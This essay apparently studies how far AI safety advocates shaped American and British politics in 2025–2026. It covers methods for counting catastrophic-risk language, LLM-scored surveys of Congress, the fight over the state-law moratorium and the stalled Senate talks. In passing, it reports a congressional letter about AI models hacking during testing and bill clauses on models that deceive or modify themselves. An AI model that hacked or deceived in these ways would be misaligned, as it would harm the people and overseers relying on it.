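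On 29 September, Trump signed a separate accord with Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that it "may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. The steps rely on the companies' own boards and auditors, so they give the centre no obvious role. Trump said he would appoint about ten people to oversee the accord. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, though two former officials told the Associated Press that it had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

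### Advocacy and other reasons for funding

Sunak wanted Britain to lead in AI, and the original announcement of the taskforce's £100 million promised domestic capability, so his ambitions are a strong alternative to advocacy as an explanation for the funding. Advocates are more likely to have changed what the taskforce did with the money than how much it received. Later ministers also had economic reasons to keep funding the institute. When it launched a £5 million research fund, the minister Feryal Clark linked the fund to growth and jobs, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

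In an April 2026 letter hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, House members urged appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully (U.S. House, 2026). The letter is evidence of effort, but OpenAI also asked for more money for the centre. OpenAI's request could count as safety advocacy under the broad definition of the movement, but it is company support under the others, and companies may have their own reasons for wanting a federal tester. Obernolte's draft framework would give the centre a permanent legal basis and preempt many state AI laws.

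Cyber incidents explain the June order better than they explain the 2027 budget request. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* attributes the order to concern about Anthropic's Mythos model. But departments normally send their budget requests to the White House about a year before the fiscal year starts, so officials had probably begun work on the increase for CAISI by autumn 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos. NIST justified the increase by citing Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

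## Catastrophic-risk language in officials' statements

Officials plan budgets a year or more ahead, but they can respond to alarming news within hours. If concern about catastrophic risk is growing, we would expect it to appear in their speeches long before it affects their spending. But statements commit officials to little, and a senator who warns of human extinction can drop the subject a month later.

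To measure this kind of language, researchers split speeches, letters and posts into passages, pick out the passages about AI, and decide which of those concern catastrophic risk. Even picking out the passages about AI takes work. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Of the 318 articles they found, only 74 were about AI. The others mentioned it in passing, for example in a list of research areas that matter for defence. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a similar project on the British Parliament, which took about half a year although the researchers had expected to run a few lines of code.

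The length of a passage also affects how much text counts as catastrophic-risk language. Bernie Sanders opened a Senate speech on 25 February by describing how AI and robotics were transforming the world (Congressional Record, 2026). If researchers split speeches into paragraphs, that opening counts only as a passage about AI. If they treat a whole speech as one passage, a single sentence about extinction makes all of it count as catastrophic-risk language.

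### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest method is to search officials' statements for terms such as "extinction", "existential risk" and "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human). Anyone can repeat the search and check the results, but it misses officials who express the same worry in other words. For example, it would miss Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's statement to the June 2025 House hearing on China, reported by Transformer, that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe".

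Word lists also count statements that use catastrophic-risk terms without expressing concern about the risk. In September 2026 Trump announced that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A word list would count this as concern about superintelligence, although Trump was describing a race he wanted to win.

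A trained classifier handles paraphrase better. Researchers label a sample of passages by hand, and software learns which combinations of words go with each label and then labels the rest. But catastrophic-risk passages are rare, so even a low error rate can produce more false positives than correct matches. In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 90% of catastrophic-risk passages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 50 of 10,000 passages about AI really concern catastrophic risk, it flags 45 of those and 199 others, or 244 in total. If the real number doubles to 100, it flags 288, an increase of only 18%.

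Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Let m be the share of passages flagged, s the share of real cases caught, and f the share of other passages wrongly flagged. The true share is

(m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 50 passages in 10,000. But if the false-positive rate f were 2.4%, the same 244 flags would imply only about five real passages. The error rates can also change over time. A classifier trained on speeches from 2023 may have learned to treat "superintelligence" as a sign of alarm, but the word became a less reliable sign once the president started using it.

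The third method is to give a language model a definition and have it label or score each passage. This needs no training sample, and the model can use context to distinguish a boast from a warning. But its labels or scores depend on how the researcher words the definition, and they may change when the company updates the model. They may also reflect information about a famous speaker in the model's training data instead of the passage itself. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried Gemma, one of Google's open models, and found its risk labels unreliable. Today's models are much better, but researchers still need to compare their labels with those of human readers.

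### Checking that people agree

Human readers disagree too, so researchers usually have two people label the same passages separately. Their rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people read 1,000 passages about AI and each flags 20 as concerning catastrophic risk, but only ten of those are the same. They agree on those ten and on the 970 that neither flagged, or 98% of the total. Yet they agree on only a third of the 30 passages that at least one of them flagged.

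Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, adjusts for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.98, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged 2% of passages at random would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 of them and both leave 0.98 × 0.98 unflagged, so p_e is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.7 before relying on the labels.

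Bruinsma and colleagues divided their articles among an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist. This brought in different perspectives, but calculating kappa requires at least two people to read the same articles.

A high kappa shows only that people apply a rule consistently. Two readers told to flag every mention of superintelligence would both wrongly flag Trump's remark, despite agreeing perfectly. Running the same language model twice has a similar weakness, because the model will probably repeat its mistakes.

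### Counts and rates

Politicians discuss AI far more than they did in 2022, so we would expect more catastrophic-risk passages even if the advocates had made no progress. To see whether the subject takes up more of the discussion, we need the rate:

risk passages per 1,000 AI passages = 1,000 × risk passages / AI passages

In this invented example, the count and the rate move in opposite directions:

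| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages about AI | 400 | 12,000 | 30 times as many |
| Passages about catastrophic risk | 4 | 60 | 15 times as many |
| Risk passages per 1,000 AI passages | 10 | 5 | Down by half |

An advocate could truthfully report that the number of passages using catastrophic-risk language had risen fifteenfold, while a critic could truthfully report that their rate had halved. The rate can also fall without anybody becoming less worried, because more politicians start talking about deepfakes, jobs and data centres. Reporting the number of different speakers also helps, since the 60 passages could come from 60 politicians or from two.

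*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of news stories, used software that tags the kind of situation each word describes. It found that danger-related tags rose from 1.76% of all tags before ChatGPT's release to 2.19% afterwards, an increase of about a quarter. Words such as "harm" and "safe" can trigger these tags, so they cover much more than catastrophe.

### What parliamentary records show

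Nobody seems to have published the share of AI mentions that refer to catastrophic risk for the Congressional Record, Hansard (the record of the British Parliament) or the European Parliament from 2022 to 2026. The best available figures count all mentions of AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* found that these rose 21% in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Catastrophic-risk mentions would also have had to rise 21% to keep their share. But 1,889 is only about 25 mentions per country, fewer than in a single debate on AI, so the total presumably doesn't include every use of the term.

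*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mainly by concerns about ethics and regulation. American politicians put more emphasis on defence. These categories are too broad to isolate catastrophic-risk language, because "ethics and regulation" could include speeches about biased hiring software as well as speeches about extinction.

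*How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research institute CAIS (unrelated to the Center for AI Safety), summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. They found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. This can be consistent with the previous finding if members talked about AI much more often but continued to say similar things.

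Collections of striking quotations can't show how common catastrophic-risk language is among officials. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) deliberately looked for American and Chinese officials and experts who acknowledged extreme risks. Their collection shows that such statements exist in both countries, but they don't present it as a measure of how common such statements are.

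A few people can raise the count of mentions of superintelligence in Hansard, as they did in early 2026. The House of Lords discussed the subject on 8, 26 and 29 January and 3 February. Lord Fairfax opened the debate on 8 January and Lord Hunt the one on 29 January, and both thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's British campaign, asked the question on 3 February. A graph of mentions would show a sharp rise, much of it due to a single campaign.

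Thirteen people spoke in the debate on 8 January. Seven used "superintelligence" or "superintelligent", and three used "extinction", so the choice of search terms can more than double the count. Baroness Harding used none of these words, although she warned that the technology could get out of control, so both counts miss at least one speaker who was clearly worried.

Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The minister, Lord Leong, said that AI must stay "safe and controllable" and that some experts expected artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas) by 2030. He mentioned neither extinction nor existential risk. Ministers, unlike backbenchers, speak for the government, so counting all 13 speeches equally would exaggerate how far official policy had moved.

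### "What Washington Says About AGI"

*What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) tried to classify every member of Congress by their public statements on AI. The study appeared on 16 January on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety advocates. Roe used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's statements, and another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The process cost a few hundred dollars.

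When GPT-4o gives a score, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Roe averaged these instead of taking only one answer. For example, if the model gives a 70% chance to a score of 90 and a 30% chance to a score of 30, the result is

0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 30 = 72

This makes the scores less erratic, but it also hides uncertainty in the scoring. A member who scores 72 may be fairly worried, or may have said something the model could interpret in two very different ways.

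The first model found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them off the charts. Roe judged that roughly 20 of the others were "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is a serious prospect, and listed 21. That is about 4% of Congress, or 5% of the members with quotes. Roe also described how each of the 21 felt about safety:

| | Listed as taking AGI seriously | At least possibly concerned about safety | Not described as concerned about safety |
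|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Republicans | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Independent (Sanders) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 7 |

Seven people on the list, a third of the total, were not described as sharing the advocates' main worry. Most of them wanted to beat China to AGI. Anyone who used belief in AGI as a sign of the advocates' influence would count them as successes, although they might vote against every safety rule the advocates proposed.

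The table fits Roe's reading of the full data. Roe found no obvious connection between taking AGI seriously and party or ideology, but most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. Roe cautions that the existential-risk chart otherwise looks mostly like noise. Members of both parties talked about China, but the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

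One commenter on Roe's post doubted that language models could score people reliably on a numerical scale. Roe agreed that the scores were noisy but thought they contained much more signal than noise. Another commenter, who had recently started working in politics, warned that public statements differ from beliefs and that some of the most articulate politicians are also the most beholden to special interests. A politician can express concern about a problem and then find a flaw in every bill that addresses it. A third responded to Roe's impression that moderates worried less about existential risk than members at either extreme. The commenter noted that most members of Congress are far from the centre, so a chart would show more worried people at the extremes even if ideology made no difference.

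Roe spot-checked the scores and found only a minor mistake in the quotes, but some of the quotes are weak evidence for the labels. Representative Eric Burlison only predicted that AI will be among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who have never heard of AGI would accept. Senator Elissa Slotkin compared AI to nuclear weapons but still got the label "not safety-pilled". Representative Dan Crenshaw is on the list because of a 2023 podcast, and Representative Don Beyer's remark about a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction dates from 2024 at the latest, because Wasil and Durgin had quoted it by then. The list therefore records what members had ever said, and totals of this kind can keep rising after members lose interest.

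*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), published on 19 November as a successor to Roe's list, gave an A or a B to 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress for statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. Claude assigned the grades, and Amram checked nearly all the senators' but fewer of the House members'. The total is almost eight times the number of people Roe listed, but Amram used different criteria and a partly different set of politicians, so the two counts don't establish an eightfold rise in concern. Concern probably did grow, given the alarm in Congress that September. Applying Amram's criteria to statements made before January 2026 and comparing the totals would show by how much.

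### Three statements from 2026

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Dave Min's office posted, has a headline about fears of "destruction", but only one of the eight members whose remarks it describes clearly raised that possibility. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Counting Maxwell Frost, who imagined the house on fire in ten years, and Min, who feared a revolution, would raise the total to three. The other concerns ranged from pornographic deepfakes to the climate.

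Crane asked a question, which is weaker evidence of belief than a claim. Roe's list included Burlison but not Crane. Burlison praised one company's factory software as the closest thing to Star Trek he had ever seen, which fits Roe's description of him as unconcerned about safety. Crane may have been responding to an advocate, since Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network was among the guests. But many members were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which had been in the news that month.

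The second statement is a 10 August letter in which Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) called on the House speaker to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The 19 signatories, all Democrats, warned that recent hacking by AI models under test might foreshadow "a much larger catastrophe". They didn't mention extinction, superintelligence or existential risk, so a search using the word list described earlier would miss the letter. A researcher who recognised the warning as catastrophic-risk language would still have to decide whether to count the letter as one statement or 19.

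The letter also includes a paragraph on unemployment and cites predictions by the heads of AI companies. Its other evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures. Advocates may have suggested the letter or helped write it, but its content can be explained without their involvement.

Sanders and Casar's proposal to ban superintelligence is much closer to what some advocates want. Sanders announced it on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to support an outright ban. The bill he and Casar unveiled on 23 September would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval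 before releasing it.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or provide "uplift" to someone designing a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra help a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task. Sanders and Casar, or their staff, must have got this specialist language from somebody who knew the field.

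Not all advocates supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two men for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group preferred "a more measured approach". A researcher who counted the bill as an example of politicians repeating the movement's language would be crediting some advocates with a proposal they declined to endorse.

### From words to influence

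Sanders justified the ban by saying that AI company leaders "acknowledge that they are losing control" of their technology. Common Dreams reports that he later said "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. If politicians are repeating what companies say, advocates may have had little influence on their language. Companies also speak to Congress directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry supplied 37% of the AI witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, more than any other group.

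Advocates can pass company leaders' words on to politicians. In the Lords debate of 8 January, at least five peers cited AI companies or the people who run them. Fairfax quoted Anthropic's chief executive on the chance of AI destroying humanity, and Baroness Ritchie quoted OpenAI on the need for more technical work. Both had thanked ControlAI for its help. Several speakers also cited the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety organised that statement, and company chiefs signed it. A researcher who traced these quotations only to their original speakers would attribute all the influence to industry.

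A politician's public thanks to an advocacy group are unusually direct evidence of its influence. In a House of Commons debate on AI safety, the MP who opened it thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping to prepare it, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*. An advocacy group's own wording has also reached Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up a bill to prevent superintelligence, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons, although such bills rarely become law.

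Even then, the politician might have spoken anyway. Fairfax said that he first raised the subject in Parliament in his twenties and spoke about it again two years before the January debate. ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians only in December 2024, so it can't have caused his initial concern. It may have made his speech better informed, or persuaded him to ask for a ban. Likewise, Roe notes that three of the members of Congress with the strongest safety views have technical backgrounds. One of them, Bill Foster, worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s.

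Distinctive phrases can help identify a source in speech, as they can in bill text. But by 2026 the ideas in the deception and self-modification clauses of the Sanders and Casar bill, like the compute threshold, had spread too widely to point to one source. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standards committee that in 2024 told companies to be cautious about models able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The House of Lords Library, whose staff write neutral briefings for peers, also discusses loss of control as a possible existential risk.

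Researchers also have to consider whether a politician wrote the words. Gillham (2026) estimated in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* that AI had probably written 8.4% of longer floor remarks in 2025 and 12.2% from January to mid-August 2026. Gillham runs a company that sells AI detection, and detectors make mistakes. But if the estimate is roughly right, two offices may use the same phrase because they asked similar chatbots for a speech. Decker found in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that the practice spreads when staff move between offices. Staff may also take favourite phrases with them.

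The order of events can rule out some explanations. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, warned in a post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for action. Sanders had announced his ban five days before Coxon's post, so it can't have been a response to Coxon, but it could have been a response to the hacking incident he cited in the announcement. The Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, so the claim that advocates influenced Sanders passes a hoop test, meaning that it meets a necessary condition but isn't proven.

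The order of events is less useful for explaining why members spoke up after Coxon, because so much happened at once. LaCasse relays a report that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to act. The election was also two months away, and many Democrats promised to deal with AI if they won a majority. Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Some of the new catastrophic-risk language may have been ordinary campaigning.

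A better test would compare politicians whom advocates had briefed with similar politicians whom they hadn't. Suppose catastrophic-risk passages rise from 2 to 8 per 1,000 AI passages in the briefed group and from 2 to 6 in the other group (invented figures). The news and other common causes would account for 4 of the 6 additional passages in the briefed group, and the briefings for at most 2. Counting statements made before each briefing would show whether the politicians who accepted briefings were already more interested in catastrophic risk.

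Researchers can also check whether politicians act on what they say by recording who sponsors bills, votes for them, or gives up something else to get them passed. Representative Ted Lieu, for instance, sounded less alarmed in 2024, but by September 2026 he had committed himself further than in any of his remarks by promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

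Officials' actions also need interpreting, because they may support AI measures for reasons other than concern about catastrophic risk. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The same lawmaker supported creating a select committee on AI because it would save their staff from learning about the subject.

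## Agenda-setting and decisions that never happen

Speeches, budgets and votes leave records that a researcher can count. A group can also influence policy by keeping a proposal from reaching a formal decision, which may leave no record. Political scientists call the result a nondecision. In AI policy, safety advocates accuse companies of using this kind of power, and critics accuse the advocates' funders of the same.

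### Theories of hidden power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl measured power by recording who got their way on important decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people are also powerful if they can confine politics to issues that don't threaten them. They imagine a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps for fear of looking disloyal or having no allies. Anyone who studied the minutes would conclude that nobody objected to the policy.

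In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz described several ways powerful people can produce a nondecision. They can threaten their challengers or buy them off, dismiss a demand as unpatriotic, or send it to a committee for prolonged study. They can also change the rules so that later demands face a new obstacle. Possible examples are easy to find in AI policy, but they may have other explanations. Roll Call reported that Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax", but he may really believe that. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his Super Intelligence Force promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days, but governments also commission assessments because they want to know the answer.

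Power can keep people from voicing their grievances, but Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no grievances in the first place. If everyone believed that nothing could slow AI down, nobody would propose slowing it down, and companies would have no proposal to defeat. This kind of power is also the hardest to measure, because a researcher has to work out what people would have wanted without it.

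John Kingdon studied how issues get onto the agenda. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three processes that run largely separately: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes. A proposal has its best chance when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows often close quickly, so advocates spend years making their proposals familiar and then attach them to whatever problem is getting attention. Kingdon also found that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and usually needs to reinforce a concern that people already had.

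The standard objection to studying nondecisions, made by Dahl's defenders, among them Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, is that infinitely many things fail to happen and a researcher could attribute any of them to hidden power. If open conflict is evidence that a group is powerful, and the absence of conflict is evidence that it is even more powerful, no evidence could count against the claim.

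Bachrach and Baratz accepted part of this. They said researchers should look for people with a grievance, and presume consensus if they find none. Lukes relied on comparisons, especially Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson studied two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, did not pass one until 1962. US Steel did little openly to prevent a law, and Crenson concluded that its reputation was enough to discourage officials from raising the subject. The comparison uses East Chicago to estimate what Gary would have done without such a dominant employer, although the cities may have differed in other ways.

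### What researchers can observe

Some nondecisions leave traces, such as a draft that its sponsors withdraw. In one case from 2024, Schumer said that he and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that Senate Republicans walked away after the election, abandoning more than a year of work. A database of bills and votes would show only that Congress did nothing. But Schumer had an obvious reason to blame Republicans, so a researcher would also want their account.

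An option can also be missing from a consultation. The White House's secret testing framework exempts open-weight (downloadable) models no matter how capable they are, and safety advocates had no draft to comment on. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exemption set off a substantial debate. The exemption might reflect lobbying by companies that release open models. Officials may also have doubted they could control a model once people had copied it.

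Sometimes a provision disappears before a vote. The House's 2025 budget bill contained an outright moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's June text did not, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). Senate Republicans were also worried about the Byrd rule, which bans provisions with no real effect on the budget from this type of bill, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, soon brought the moratorium back in a form he hoped would comply. Advocates could therefore easily take more credit for the omission than they deserve.

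An anticipated veto is harder to see. A contested bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, but overriding a president's veto takes 67, and two thirds of the House. If 62 senators support a bill that the president has promised to veto, their leaders may not spend time on it. It then looks the same in the records as a bill with ten supporters. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask senators privately how they would have voted, or check whether the sponsors stopped work or weakened the text soon after the veto threat.

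### The moratorium on state AI laws

A moratorium on state AI laws can itself produce nondecisions, since it would discourage legislators from proposing laws that nobody could enforce. The House version would have lasted ten years. Cruz tied his version to federal grants, so only states that paused their AI laws could share $500 million for AI infrastructure. Opponents warned that states that refused might also lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) notes that senators then cut the pause to five years.

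The shorter pause came from a deal between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. Advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole in the deal. Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only the Republican Thom Tillis voting against it.

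The contest was much closer than this margin suggests. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) counted at least four Republicans on the record against the moratorium the night before: Blackburn, Susan Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. With all 47 Democrats and their independent allies, that made 51 votes, a bare majority. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and nobody else had switched, the amendment would have had 50 votes and failed. Once the amendment was going to pass, even Cruz voted for it.

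The coalition against the moratorium was unusually broad:

- Republican governors: CFO Dive reports that 17 of them asked congressional leaders to remove the provision.
- Other state officials: legislators and attorneys general of both parties wanted to keep their power to make and enforce AI laws.
- Children's and consumer groups: a document from Cantwell's side of the committee, the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, cites a coalition of more than 130 organisations.
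- Conservative populists: Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the activist Mike Davis attacked the moratorium as a gift to big technology companies, as Nguyen describes in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.
- Labour unions and religious organisations.
- AI safety advocates: PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* mentions them alongside state and local lawmakers.

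Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists most of these opponents but doesn't name an AI safety group. The most important individual decision was probably Blackburn's. In a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she said the deal could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and did not mention catastrophic risk. Children's advocates or Nashville musicians are more likely to have changed her mind than people worried about superintelligence.

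The safety advocates still deserve some credit. We could define their influence as the chance that the moratorium would fail with their help minus the chance that it would fail without it. If those chances were 95% and 90% (invented figures), the advocates made a difference of five percentage points. But this method understates each member's influence when a coalition is larger than it needs to be. Suppose that any two of three groups could block a proposal, and all three oppose it. The proposal would still fail if any one group dropped out, so each group scores zero, even though together they blocked it.

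Game theorists handle this with the Shapley value, which averages each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could have joined. In the example, the second group to join always makes the difference, so each group gets a third of the credit. Nobody could calculate this precisely for the moratorium, but the safety groups' share would almost certainly be small, because Republican senators had more reason to listen to Republican governors than to them.

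Safety advocates may also have helped cause the fight over the moratorium. While Congress was debating it in June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and California was considering SB 53. If advocates had achieved nothing in the states, AI companies would have had less reason to ask Congress for protection from state laws.

### The order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same aim without Congress. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the laws the administration considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money. The order also called for a proposed federal law overriding state rules, with exceptions that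 included child safety.

That exception probably reflects who had won the argument in July. The order made no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk, which suggests the administration saw less political danger in offending safety advocates than in offending parents.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but the order could still have a large effect if legislators stopped writing bills because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia to drop his transparency bill in Utah, but such cases rarely become public. To look for others, a researcher could list the AI bills legislators announced before the order, identify those that were never introduced, and ask the sponsors why. The researcher could also follow Crenson and compare states that had a lot of broadband money at stake with states that had little.

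Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois adopted an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse the Illinois law, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Smaller states with fewer lawyers and tighter budgets may have been easier to discourage.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

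The Senate talks began before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, though they seemed to follow his resignation. On 30 July, Amy Klobuchar said that she and the majority leader, John Thune, would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Aides told Roll Call that it built on a bill the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz was also involved, because his committee would have to approve it. Coxon's warning can't be why the senators started, though it may have made them more ambitious or given them a reason to hurry.

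Nobody published a draft, so what we know of its contents comes from anonymous aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters reprint, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products.

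On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), with the minimum they would expect from a federal law. At least six of the organisations are AI safety groups under the narrow definition, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) itself. Their demands make it possible to estimate preference attainment even though the bill never appeared:

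| Subject | What the signatories wanted | What the draft reportedly contained |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Mandatory standards set by the government | A duty of care, with a power to block unsafe models |
| Testing | Mandatory independent audits | Tests by government auditors |
| State laws | Freedom for states to go further than federal law | A ban on enforcing state laws on certain risks |

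The advocates would have got much of what they wanted on the first two subjects and lost on the third. Reuters had reported these terms by 15 September, so the advocates' letter can't have produced them, but private lobbying might have.

The talks may have stalled for several reasons. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them, and she opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Time was also short, since the House planned to sit for only one more week before the election. Johnson said that companies could "self-police", and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even if the senators had agreed on a bill, the House was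 unlikely to take it up and the president was unlikely to sign it.

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a different explanation from Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet. Punchbowl's sources said that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished deal on hold. The company wanted developers to be required to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If this is right, Anthropic, which belongs to the movement under the broad definition, helped stall the most ambitious federal safety bill so far. But the sources were unnamed and may have wanted to shift the blame.

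On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone, six days after Gold had reported that the bill was gaining momentum. At the end of the month, Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that."

The talks meet Bachrach and Baratz's first condition for a nondecision, because many people wanted a bill and no senator had to vote on one. But the subject was hardly hidden, since the majority leader was discussing a power to block AI models. In 2023, that discussion would have been a major agenda-setting success for the advocates. They also avoided an outcome they opposed when the talks failed, because state laws on catastrophic risk remained enforceable.

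A clearer example came when Cruz, during his own negotiations, blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so most of the Senate never had to take a position. We can't tell from the objection alone whether Cruz wanted to kill the idea or preferred to deal with the issue in the bill he was negotiating.

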